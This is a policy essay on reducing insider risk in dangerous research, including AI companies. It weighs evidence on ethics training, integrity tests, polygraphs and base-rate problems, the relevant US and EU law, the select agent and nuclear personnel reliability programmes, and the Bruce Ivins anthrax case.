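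In the group that had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. Singer and Cokelet had predicted a fall. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect, partly because professional ethicists do not seem to behave better than other people. The three repeated the exercise in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), and the share fell from 51% to 42% among 113 students. Purchases in a comparison group of 226 students did not change.

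There are reasons for caution. In the 2020 study, students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and exactly 18 people in each group used them for a vegetarian or vegan meal, about 10% of those who redeemed one. This test gives no sign that the class worked, though that may be because a free lunch feels like a treat. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have responded to their example more than to the arguments. For most students, the receipts ended within about two months of the class. The teaching may even have backfired in the charity group, where students who had read an argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending.

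Even so, these experiments are the best evidence that a short ethics class can change what people do. But people can choose a different lunch with little sacrifice and without anyone else's agreement. An engineer who wants to delay a release has to persuade a manager and may lose a bonus or a job, so a class would probably have less effect on that decision.

### Trials with computing and AI students

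Recent studies of computing students rely heavily on self-ratings. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, asked 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea to discuss a smart lens that records what its wearer sees. Three AI participants with different ethical outlooks joined each group of three students for a session of about an hour. Afterwards, the students rated both their awareness of ethical issues (*d* = 1.43) and their ability to reason about consequences (*d* = 1.28) far higher than before.

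These effects are very large, but the study had no control group, and the students answered the second questionnaire right after the discussion. One item was a statement that the respondent knows product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. Almost anyone would agree with that more strongly after an hour on the subject. The students may well have learned to notice more, but their ratings do not show whether they would notice a similar problem in their own work a month later.

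Self-ratings may also be a poor measure of learning, because they can fall as people learn. In *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, engineers who had taken a graduate ethics course reported feeling better prepared to face scientific wrongdoing. But in earlier research, students who had taken a week-long module felt less prepared than those who had not, perhaps because they had discovered how much they did not know.

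*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) compares computing students who had taken ethics courses with students who had not. The first group had a stronger sense that they could make a difference, but also more faith in technology as a solution to social problems. That faith might make an engineer less careful. The comparison cannot show that the courses caused either attitude, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

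A randomised trial would avoid that problem. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned students in a compulsory computing course to one of four lessons, ranging from a brief reminder to exercises with automated feedback, and offered them a further test about six weeks later. Brief instruction made students better at writing prompts that helped them learn. The lesson was part of a lab on the ethical use of AI, but the trial measured a skill, so it cannot show whether students cheated less. It does show that a university can randomise compulsory teaching. An AI company could randomise its staff's ethics training in the same way and then compare how often each group reported problems.

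Nobody seems to have tested whether ethics training changes what engineers do. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists as an open question whether ethics teaching in theoretical computer science even improves students' ethical reasoning in later technical courses.

Any gains may also fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Horton and colleagues in which computing students' interest in ethics and confidence in handling it rose after one module. The scores dropped between semesters, and a new module restored them. Extra modules within the same semester did not increase students' confidence. This suggests an annual refresher would be more useful than one long course.

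### Conduct under commercial pressure

Abdalla and colleagues' own study comes closest to the conditions that engineers face. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from universities that required some ethics teaching. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six named considerations. Some had applied to a company involved in a practice that worried them. After the survey gave them examples of what the company had done, only 55% of these respondents said they were less likely to apply for jobs there. One respondent wrote, "More money (and to an extent, prestige) means further compromised morals. Unfortunately".

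This does not prove that the courses failed. We cannot tell whether the students would have cared even less without them, because there was no comparison group of similar students who had not been taught ethics. Many were also desperate for work, and someone can rank pay first and still refuse to do something terrible. The survey covered matters on which reasonable people disagree, such as military work and privacy, not acts like helping someone start a pandemic.

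The respondents also tended to think that others in their field cared less than they did. For example, 26% had no concern about working for a company that harmed people's mental health, but 43% thought others in their field had none. Discussing cases together might correct this impression, and an engineer who knows that colleagues share her worry may find it easier to speak up.

An older experiment shows how much even mild pressure can matter. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. The subject of the talk made no statistically significant difference, but an experiment with only 40 students could have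 missed a fairly large effect.

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software engineers raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities, according to McNamara and colleagues. More training in spotting ethical problems would not have helped much, because these engineers had already spotted the problem. The scandal cost the company about $30 billion, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States.

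Training engineers to notice dangers helps less when few of them would report what they notice, as a hypothetical example shows. Say five engineers work on a project, each has a 20% chance of noticing a danger, and half of those who notice it will report it. Each then has a 10% chance of reporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A course that raises the chance of noticing to 30% raises the chance of a report to 56%. But if only one in ten of those who notice would dare to report, the same course raises the chance of a report from 10% to just 14%.

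### Experience with compulsory training

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required ethics training under its training grants since 1990. Its 2009 guidance calls for at least eight hours of instruction, with substantial face-to-face discussion, at least once every four years. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a looser rule that leaves most of the content to universities. Since 2010, universities have had to certify that they have a plan to train the students and postdoctoral researchers it funds, and in 2023 the NSF extended the requirement to senior researchers.

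Trisha Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *America COMPETES at 5 Years*, examined 108 research universities' training plans under the NSF rule. At 82% of them, trainees could meet the requirement with online courses alone. Only 18% required some face-to-face teaching for all trainees, and 1% varied the content by discipline. Some universities just gave undergraduates a handout. If a law told AI companies to train their engineers but did not say how, many would probably offer similarly minimal training.

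It is unclear whether even good ethics courses reduce misconduct. In a 2007 survey of more than 3,000 NIH-funded scientists, Melissa Anderson and colleagues found no consistent link between ethics training and the misbehaviour scientists admitted to. The survey could not separate the effect of training from other differences between the scientists, and some may have lied.

The case for teaching people to notice risks is stronger, because many scientists have never thought about misuse. From 2004, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars with life scientists in more than a dozen countries. They found that most participants knew little about the Biological Weapons Convention and rarely considered that others might misuse their work. Giulio Mancini and James Revill looked at life science teaching in 57 European universities in 2008 and found only three with a specific biosecurity module.

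Scientists who worry about misuse sometimes change what they do. The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed American life scientists for a 2009 report. About 15% of respondents said that concern about dual use had led them to act, for example by avoiding a project or a collaboration, although no rule required it. Only about a fifth of the scientists invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. We also don't know whether those who acted avoided dangerous work or merely gave up useful research.

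The European Union has tried a much broader requirement. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had enough "AI literacy". This means the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. The article did not prescribe a syllabus, exam or certificate, and the Act set no specific fine for ignoring it. A company could comply by teaching office workers not to trust everything a chatbot tells them, which is sensible but has little to do with dual-use research.

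In its original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, the European Commission sought to remove this duty from companies and have governments and the Commission encourage them to train their staff instead. It argued that a single duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. The EU's data protection authorities replied that encouragement should supplement the duty, not replace it. The Commission's objection was reasonable for a rule that covered everyone from AI laboratories to small shops, but a duty limited to developers of the most capable models would affect far fewer companies and could be much more specific.

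### Should training be compulsory?

The main argument for making training mandatory is that people cannot report risks they do not see, and those who most need a course may be the least likely to choose it. A few hours of training is also a small burden compared with a permit or a background check. Even a weak effect could be worth $40 million if it prevented one serious accident. But because training is cheap, a company or government that wants to look responsible can order a course and put off more expensive measures, such as better security.

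Compulsory courses easily become a formality, as the NSF's experience suggests. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring courses to discuss realistic cases and by testing whether staff report planted problems. They could also start with a randomised trial and drop the requirement if trained staff behaved no differently from untrained staff. But more detailed rules would cost more to enforce, and a company could teach its staff to pass whatever test the regulator chose.

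Training may also shift blame from companies to individuals. After an accident, managers could point out that the engineer had taken the course and should have spoken up. Earlier research that Abdalla and colleagues cite found that software engineers often lacked the power to act on their concerns, especially about how customers would use a product. A company could give them that power by letting them pause a release until an independent team has looked at their concerns, and the law could protect those who report dangers outside the company. California's SB 53 already gives some protection to certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Managers should have to take the course too, since they usually make the final decision.

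Some people object that the state should not teach contested values, which is a serious worry with AI. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 48% of respondents had no concern about their work having military uses, while 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Teachers can also strongly influence students' views. In the 2020 meat study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one teaching assistant to 59% under another, although chance may explain part of the gap. A compulsory course could avoid most of this dispute by concentrating on harms nearly everyone condemns, such as mass killing, and presenting arguments on both sides of questions like military work.

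A course on misuse might give ideas to the few people who want to do harm, which Hagendorff listed as a possible side effect of risk education. The danger seems small for experienced engineers, who already know more about their models than a general course would tell them. Teachers can also explain how to recognise and report a risk without giving instructions for causing it. But an engineer who wants to do harm will not change his mind because of a course, and may learn from it which behaviour would make his colleagues suspicious.

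## Whether tests and checks can identify dangerous staff

Before letting an engineer do dangerous work, an employer can check his record, give him a written test, have a psychologist interview him or give him a polygraph (lie detector) test. None of these directly measures an intention to misuse a virus or an AI model, so the employer has to infer it from evidence such as a conviction, an attitude or a racing heart.

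### What records can predict

A background check can reveal a false identity, which is by itself a good reason to reject someone. Most other findings, such as convictions or debts, matter only if they predict what the person will do next.

Criminal records predict further crime, but less well as time passes. In 2009 the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura published a study of people first arrested in New York State in 1980. After roughly four to eight years without another arrest, depending on their age and offence, these people were no more likely to commit a crime than others of their age.

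The workplace evidence on criminal records is mixed. Jennifer Lundquist and colleagues (2018) found that US military recruits with serious criminal records were no more likely than other recruits to be discharged for poor performance, and were promoted faster. However, the military had picked these recruits individually, so they were probably more reliable than most people with similar records. Dylan Minor and colleagues (2018) found that sales staff with criminal records were more likely than those without to lose their jobs for misconduct.

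Neither study provides much evidence about people who would steal a model or release a virus, which very few employees ever do. A foreign intelligence service would also presumably send someone with a clean record.

### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct. In overt tests, applicants answer questions about their views on stealing and sometimes about whether they have done it. Personality-based tests use less obvious questions to measure traits such as reliability. Researchers judge a test by the correlation between scores and later behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

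The best-known evidence is *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), published in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). It combined 665 correlations and found an average correlation of 0.47 between test scores and misconduct at work. But the average was 0.58 when researchers asked people to admit misconduct and only 0.32 when they used outside evidence, such as employers' records. In the studies most like real hiring, which tested applicants and later used outside evidence of what they did, the correlation was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13.

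*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) gives a less favorable assessment. Across 104 studies, test scores had a correlation with misconduct of 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when it was taken from employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Companies that sell the tests produced many of the studies. Their studies found an average correlation with job performance of 0.27, compared with 0.12 in other studies.

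The two teams disagree about which studies to include. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the newer analysis covered only part of the evidence. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria. Employers' records also miss undiscovered misconduct, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.15.

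Suppose half of a company's staff break a rule and a test divides the staff into two equal groups. With a correlation of 0.15, about 57% of the worse-scoring group and 43% of the better-scoring group would be rule-breakers. With a correlation of 0.42, the figures would be 71% and 29%.

Very dangerous people are much rarer than rule-breakers. A test that flags the worst-scoring 5% of staff would flag about 36% of the most dangerous one in 1,000 if the correlation between scores and behaviour were 0.39, and about 12% if it were 0.15. These estimates assume that scores and behaviour both follow bell curves.

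Even those figures apply to spies only if spying is an extreme form of ordinary employee misconduct, such as stealing stationery. Ones and her co-authors suspect that integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness. If they are right, a patient spy who arrives on time and follows every minor rule might get an excellent score.

### Clinical interviews

A psychologist can ask follow-up questions and may notice a grievance or a crisis that a questionnaire would miss. But clinicians are only moderately good at predicting violence, even among people they have good reason to worry about. Charles Lidz and colleagues (1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. They found that 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not caused concern.

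Structured assessments, which score a fixed list of risk factors, have a similar problem. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed studies of about 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Nearly a quarter of them went on to offend. Among people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, typically 41% later committed a violent offence. If the same tools were used on AI engineers, that share would be much lower, because so few engineers would ever be violent.

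### Polygraphs

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. According to *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, banks use it to screen job applicants and to regularly check employees in sensitive posts. The test is based on the assumption that lying changes these signals in a recognisable way, but fear and many other things can change them too.

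The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the most thorough assessment, concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific event, such as a theft, at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding. Two people who have committed the same minor breach may understand a question about whether they have ever mishandled secrets differently, and react differently to it.

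People may also be able to learn to beat a polygraph test. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow.

A polygraph examiner can catch more spies by treating weaker reactions as suspicious, but this also flags more innocent people. American agencies seem to have chosen to flag few people. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, only 290 people, or 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something important. The National Research Council thought most serious spies would pass tests marked this leniently.

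In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar found that the quality of research had changed little since the council's report and that its main conclusions still held.

### Five dangerous people among 5,000

Dangerous people are rare, which is a problem for every screening method. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom would misuse their access. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the trait being tested for, is one in 1,000. If a test catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags four of the five and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless staff. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is 4 ÷ 254, or about 1.6%.

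The company could give a second, equally accurate test to everyone who fails the first. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the second clears 95% of the harmless people who failed the first, but it also clears a fifth of the dangerous ones.

| Who counts as a risk | Dangerous people flagged, on average | Harmless people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
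|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails one test | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Anyone who fails two independent tests | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Anyone who fails three independent tests | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Anyone who fails at least one of two independent tests | 4.8 | 487 | 1% |

Real tests are unlikely to be independent. An anxious person may react strongly to a polygraph and also worry an interviewer, while a good liar may get past both. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the harmless people who had failed the first, instead of 5%, about 125 of them would fail both. Only about 2.5% of the people who failed both would then be dangerous. The National Research Council found no serious research on how well combinations of screening methods work.

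The example also assumes a more accurate test than is realistic. The council considered a similar case with 10,000 employees and ten spies, using a polygraph more accurate than it thought realistic. To catch eight of the spies, the test had to flag about 1,600 innocent people, or 16% of them. A stricter standard of proof would flag about 40 innocent people but miss eight of the ten spies.

The base rate of dangerous staff in AI companies is unknown. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Suppose the true rate were ten times as high, to allow for undetected spies. A company of 5,000 would then have half a spy on average, and someone who failed the first test would have a less than 0.2% chance of being dangerous. AI companies may attract more spies than that, and lesser offences, such as leaking to a journalist, are surely more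 common.

Polygraphs make more sense when investigators already have a short list of suspects. In September 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) described an investigation into leaks to journalists. If one of the 50 was the leaker and the test was as accurate as the one in the example, a person who failed would have about a 25% chance of being the leaker, which is enough to justify further investigation but not dismissal.

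### Changes after hiring

A test at hiring can miss someone who becomes dangerous years later. Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets in 1985, when he was short of money. An employee may also develop a grievance, or a foreign government may threaten his family. *Quest for Truth*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2008 study in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect a person's future behaviour or intentions.

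The US government has responded by moving to continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records produce alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that the main vetting agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with few exceptions, at the end of June. Continuous vetting should reveal an arrest or serious debts sooner, but a secret approach from a foreign spy may leave no record.

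The alerts also have to be investigated, which is partly why the agency's backlog of investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 cases in the spring of 2026. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that government contractors have complained about how the agency handles alerts.

AI could reduce the labor this work requires. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described using AI for many tiny decisions and then passing the results to a human. Other agencies, including the Transportation Department, use AI to look for foreign ties among researchers who apply for grants (Graham, 2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*).

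Faster checks would help a company clear the 250 harmless people in the example in days instead of months. But they would not make the first test more accurate, and employers are tempted to screen more people when checks are cheap. Using AI to detect lies is more doubtful. Critics quoted in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argue that reading people's minds from their voices or faces has no scientific basis and would compound errors.

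### Deterrence

A weak test could still be useful if people believe it works. If a polygraph would catch only one of five dangerous people, but fear of it kept two others from applying, it would keep out three of the five. People also confess to polygraph examiners, and security officials told the National Research Council that these confessions were often more useful than a background check. But the council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than during a fake one they believe is real.

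The council thought polygraph screening was likely to deter people but found little research on this. AI researchers may be especially hard to deter, since they can easily look up how inaccurate polygraphs are, and trained spies may be the hardest. Screening can also put off harmless applicants, including people with rare skills who could easily work somewhere else.

The greater danger is that security officials believe in the test themselves. The council met many officials who thought that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. If a company relaxes its other precautions for employees who pass, a weak test can leave it less safe than it would be with no test.

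### Illness, treatment and discrimination

Mental illness is a poor guide to malice. Most people with a mental illness never hurt anyone, and many spies and thieves have no diagnosis. Psychopathy, Miller and Selgelid's example, is a more plausible warning sign because psychopaths lack remorse. About 1% of adults are psychopaths, so a company of 5,000 might employ 50. Even if each of them were ten times as likely as other employees to misuse their access, excluding all 50 would remove, on average, only about 9% of the employees who would misuse it.

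Screening can also discourage employees from admitting that they need help, so conditions such as depression go untreated and the employer doesn't find out about them. *Mental health screening amongst police officers* compared officers' answers to an anonymous questionnaire with their answers to the same questions from their employer. Officers disclosed only about three-quarters of their symptoms to the employer, and those with the most severe symptoms were the most likely to under-report. In a survey of 3,765 American pilots that William Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022, 56% said they had avoided healthcare because they feared losing their medical certificate. That figure is worrying even though pilots who had avoided healthcare may have been keener to respond.

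Employers can reduce this problem by keeping treatment records away from security staff and asking only about conditions that affect judgement or reliability. The US government's security clearance form states that counselling is not in itself a reason to refuse an applicant, but this helps only if applicants believe it.

Political and national criteria are unfair to the many harmless people they exclude, and they miss dangerous people who do not fit the stereotype. Ames and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, were both born in the United States. Radical opinions are also much weaker grounds for exclusion than membership of a terrorist organisation, Miller and Selgelid's other example. In AI, a loose definition of extremism could exclude employees who think their own company is reckless. These employees may be more likely to leak documents, but also more likely to report a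 real danger.

### What the law allows

American law depends heavily on the method of screening, while European law is stricter about what information employers may collect.

| Method | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record check | Generally legal; an outside firm needs the applicant's written permission | Legal only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it |
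| Integrity test | Legal in most states | Legal if the employer can justify collecting the data |
| Psychological test that could reveal an illness | Not before a job offer; afterwards, only under strict conditions | Strict limits on the use of health data |
| Polygraph | Illegal for most private employers, with exceptions; legal for governments | No general EU ban; national law and data-protection rules apply |

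The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private American employers from screening staff with lie detectors, including voice stress analysers. It makes an exception for investigations of specific losses, such as a theft, if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects them. An AI company could therefore ask suspected employees with access to take a polygraph after someone stole its model weights, but could not test all staff as a precaution. The exception fits the evidence fairly well, since polygraphs work better when they concern a specific event and the people tested are likely suspects. The federal government can also test employees of some contractors that do secret work.

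Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may require a medical examination after making a job offer if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one. It can withdraw the offer because of a disability only for reasons that are job-related and necessary to the business. Examinations of current staff have to meet a similar standard. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a well-known personality test, counted as a medical examination because it could reveal mental disorders. Tests that measure only honesty or work habits generally do not count.

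Federal law also bans discrimination based on national origin, though an employer can reject someone who lacks a security clearance that the job legally requires. Federal law does not generally stop private employers from discriminating against people for their politics, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, protects employees' political activity.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of information about health, ethnic origin and political opinions. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because a person who fears losing a job cannot freely refuse. With some exceptions, people also have a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computers. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes AI that evaluates job applicants as high-risk,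 although the resulting duties will not apply until December 2027.

A research permit law could authorise some checks that employers cannot now do on their own, such as criminal record checks in Europe. It would still have to respect fundamental rights, so lawmakers would need to show that the checks were necessary and no wider than the danger required.

### Checks for a few posts

Supporters of screening can answer many of these objections by limiting it to the few people who could do the most damage. Suppose 50 of the company's 5,000 employees can copy the weights of its best model. If only those 50 were screened, the test in the example would wrongly flag two or three people instead of 250, and the company could investigate each one carefully.

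Testing a smaller group does not by itself make the test more accurate, as the National Research Council pointed out in response to a similar proposal for the FBI. If one in 1,000 people in these posts is dangerous, a flagged person still has a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. But spies presumably seek out the posts with the best access, and if one in 100 people in these posts were dangerous, the chance would rise to about 14%.

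Fairness would also require an appeal and a rule against dismissing anyone because of a test alone. The US Energy Department had such a rule for polygraphs at the time of the council's study. A company could move a flagged employee to other work on full pay while it investigates. That burden is modest compared with the harm a thief could do, although rumours may damage the employee's reputation even if the company later clears him.

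Narrow screening would still miss some dangerous people. A company can limit the damage they do by letting fewer employees copy the weights and by requiring two people to approve each copy.

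## What happened in laboratories that already screen staff

The United States already screens people in a small number of sensitive posts in biology. Since 2003, federal rules have barred people from working with certain germs and toxins until the FBI has checked their records. These materials, known as select agents, include anthrax, Ebola virus, smallpox and ricin.

David Franz, in *The Dual Use Dilemma*, traces the rules to a 1995 fraud in which a man in Ohio used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria from a large collection of microbes. The authorities found out because he grew impatient and phoned to ask about his order. The rules that followed in 1997 covered only transfers between laboratories, so a laboratory that already had plague bacteria could keep them without telling anyone. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use, and added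 checks on staff.

### How the select agent programme works

A laboratory and its staff now have to meet five requirements:

1. The laboratory registers. It lists the select agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect it before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory must typically renew every three years.
2. The FBI carries out a "security risk assessment" of each person. This is an electronic search of records, with no interview or psychological test. Approval lasts three years.
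3. If the laboratory holds any "Tier 1" agents, the ones that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, it must also judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access. It must keep doing so afterwards, partly by having staff report problems of their own and their colleagues'.
4. Staff take training in safety, security and emergencies before they start, with a refresher every year. Tier 1 laboratories add an annual briefing on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.
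5. The laboratory keeps an inventory, gets approval for each transfer and reports any theft, loss or accidental release at once. A few kinds of experiment, such as making an agent resistant to drugs, need separate permission.

The law denies access to fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people who are in the country illegally, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also excludes anyone the authorities have committed to a mental institution or formally found mentally incapable. It bars members of terrorist organisations and, unless they are US permanent residents, citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

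The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* says the aim is to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who might intend to misuse them. But nearly all the grounds for denying access concern a person's past or legal status, so someone who has never been in trouble will normally pass, whatever they intend.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had approval, according to the latest official figures (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Officials granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals during the year and refused 18 people, about 0.4% of the total. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost.

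| Reason for refusal | People refused in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In the country illegally | 7 |
| Conviction for a serious crime | 6 |
| Illegal drug use | 3 |
| Indictment for a serious crime | 1 |
| Formal finding of mental incapacity | 1 |

None of the 18 had been refused because of ties to terrorism, but this is hard to interpret. The check may deter terrorists from applying, or there may have been none to deter. Laboratories also have little reason to put forward somebody they expect to fail. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI managed the checks effectively, but that conclusion concerns administration and doesn't establish whether the people the FBI refused were dangerous.

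The suitability checks for Tier 1 agents are harder to assess because the rules let each laboratory choose its method. A laboratory might phone a few referees or hire a psychologist. Of the 230 organisations, 119 had registered for Tier 1 agents, so these checks affect many people, but the official count of refusals covers only the FBI's part of the screening.

### Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons and army laboratories

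The armed forces screen people who handle nuclear weapons much more thoroughly. Since the 1960s, the Defense Department has run a personnel reliability programme, which vets staff before they get access to dangerous materials and keeps checking them afterwards. An official in the person's own unit interviews them and reviews their security investigation, work record and medical history. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must then report anything that might affect the person's reliability. The army introduced a similar programme for its biodefence laboratories a few years after the anthrax letters.

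| | Select agents in general | Tier 1 agents | Nuclear weapons and army biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | FBI check every three years | The same FBI check, plus whatever the laboratory adds | Security investigation and review of work record |
| Medical history | Only formal commitments or findings of incapacity | Laboratory decides | Medical staff review it |
| Drug tests | Not required | Laboratory decides | Required |
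| Checks between renewals | Few | Reports by staff on themselves and colleagues | Continuous, by supervisors, doctors and colleagues |

An official can also suspend someone briefly without accusing them of anything, for example while they take a strong painkiller or go through a divorce. This makes it easier to act on a weak warning sign. It may also make people more willing to admit a problem, though anyone who expects a suspension to damage their career still has a reason to keep quiet.

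The nuclear programme has removed far more people than the FBI check. In the mid-1970s, when it covered more than 100,000 people, it disqualified about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4%, often for drug use, drinking or poor conduct. These are reasonable grounds for keeping even a loyal person away from nuclear weapons, so the figure doesn't show how many saboteurs the programme stopped, if any.

Screening also depends on colleagues speaking up, which they don't always do. In 2014, during an unrelated drugs investigation, the Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile launch officers had cheated on proficiency tests or had known that others were cheating. Two years later, investigators found that a group of airmen who guarded missiles in Wyoming had been taking LSD together off duty. According to the Associated Press, one member's post on social media exposed the group.

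### The case of Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the most important case for judging laboratory screening, though the case is disputed. In September and October that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The wording of the letters suggested Islamist terrorists, but the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had kept since the early 1980s.

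Investigators first suspected the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Fort Detrick in the late 1990s and had access to the strain. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), he also seemed to know how to carry out an anthrax attack by post, and in 2001 he had obtained several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. But biodefence experts often worked through such scenarios for training, and he had a persistent infection at the time. Investigators eventually cleared him, and the government paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. A screening panel looking for suspicious facts might well have flagged him.

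By 2007, genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores called RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at Fort Detrick since 1980, had created it and looked after it. The Justice Department's case against him rested on several other facts as well:

- He had worked alone in the laboratory at night and at weekends just before each set of letters went out, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a convincing reason.
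- The anthrax vaccine research to which he had given his career was in trouble in the summer of 2001, and it recovered after the attacks.
- The letters came from a postbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside a building used by a student sorority. He had been obsessed with that sorority for about 40 years and had burgled two of its houses elsewhere.

Ivins died in July 2008 after taking an overdose, before prosecutors could charge him. No court ever tested the evidence.

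He had a long psychiatric history. In 2000 he told two colleagues by email that he was having delusional thoughts. He took antipsychotic and antidepressant drugs at various times from then until his death. He also stole the password of one of these colleagues and read her email. One of his therapists told a court in 2008 that he had plotted revenge with poison as early as 2000.

### What the screening missed

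In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. CBS News' *Panel* describes its findings. About a year before the army hired him, Ivins had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but named the psychiatrist on other disclosure forms. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax.

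This was mainly a failure to follow up, and no new psychological test was needed to prevent it. The Washington Times (2011) reports that one of the panel's 14 recommendations was to grant clearance only to people who agree to release their medical records. That would have helped with Ivins, though it might lead other scientists to avoid treatment, as many pilots do.

Later safeguards did not remove Ivins either. The FBI had been checking laboratory staff for about five years when he died, but the law excludes people for mental illness only after a formal commitment or finding, and the authorities did not commit him for treatment until the last weeks of his life. The ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that his clearance allowed him into the most dangerous laboratories until 10 July 2008. Investigators cannot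 have left him there just to avoid alerting him, because they had openly searched his home eight months earlier.

### Doubts about the FBI's conclusion

At the FBI's request, the National Research Council reviewed the science behind the investigation. It reported in 2011 that the spores were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where they came from. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another batch. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, because someone would have had to grow and purify new spores from it.

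The Justice Department also said that very few people could have made such pure spores, but the council found no scientific basis for estimating the skill required. Preparing the spores could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months, and the council found no scientific basis for narrowing that range. It did not examine the emails, the late nights or the other evidence from the criminal investigation, and it took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

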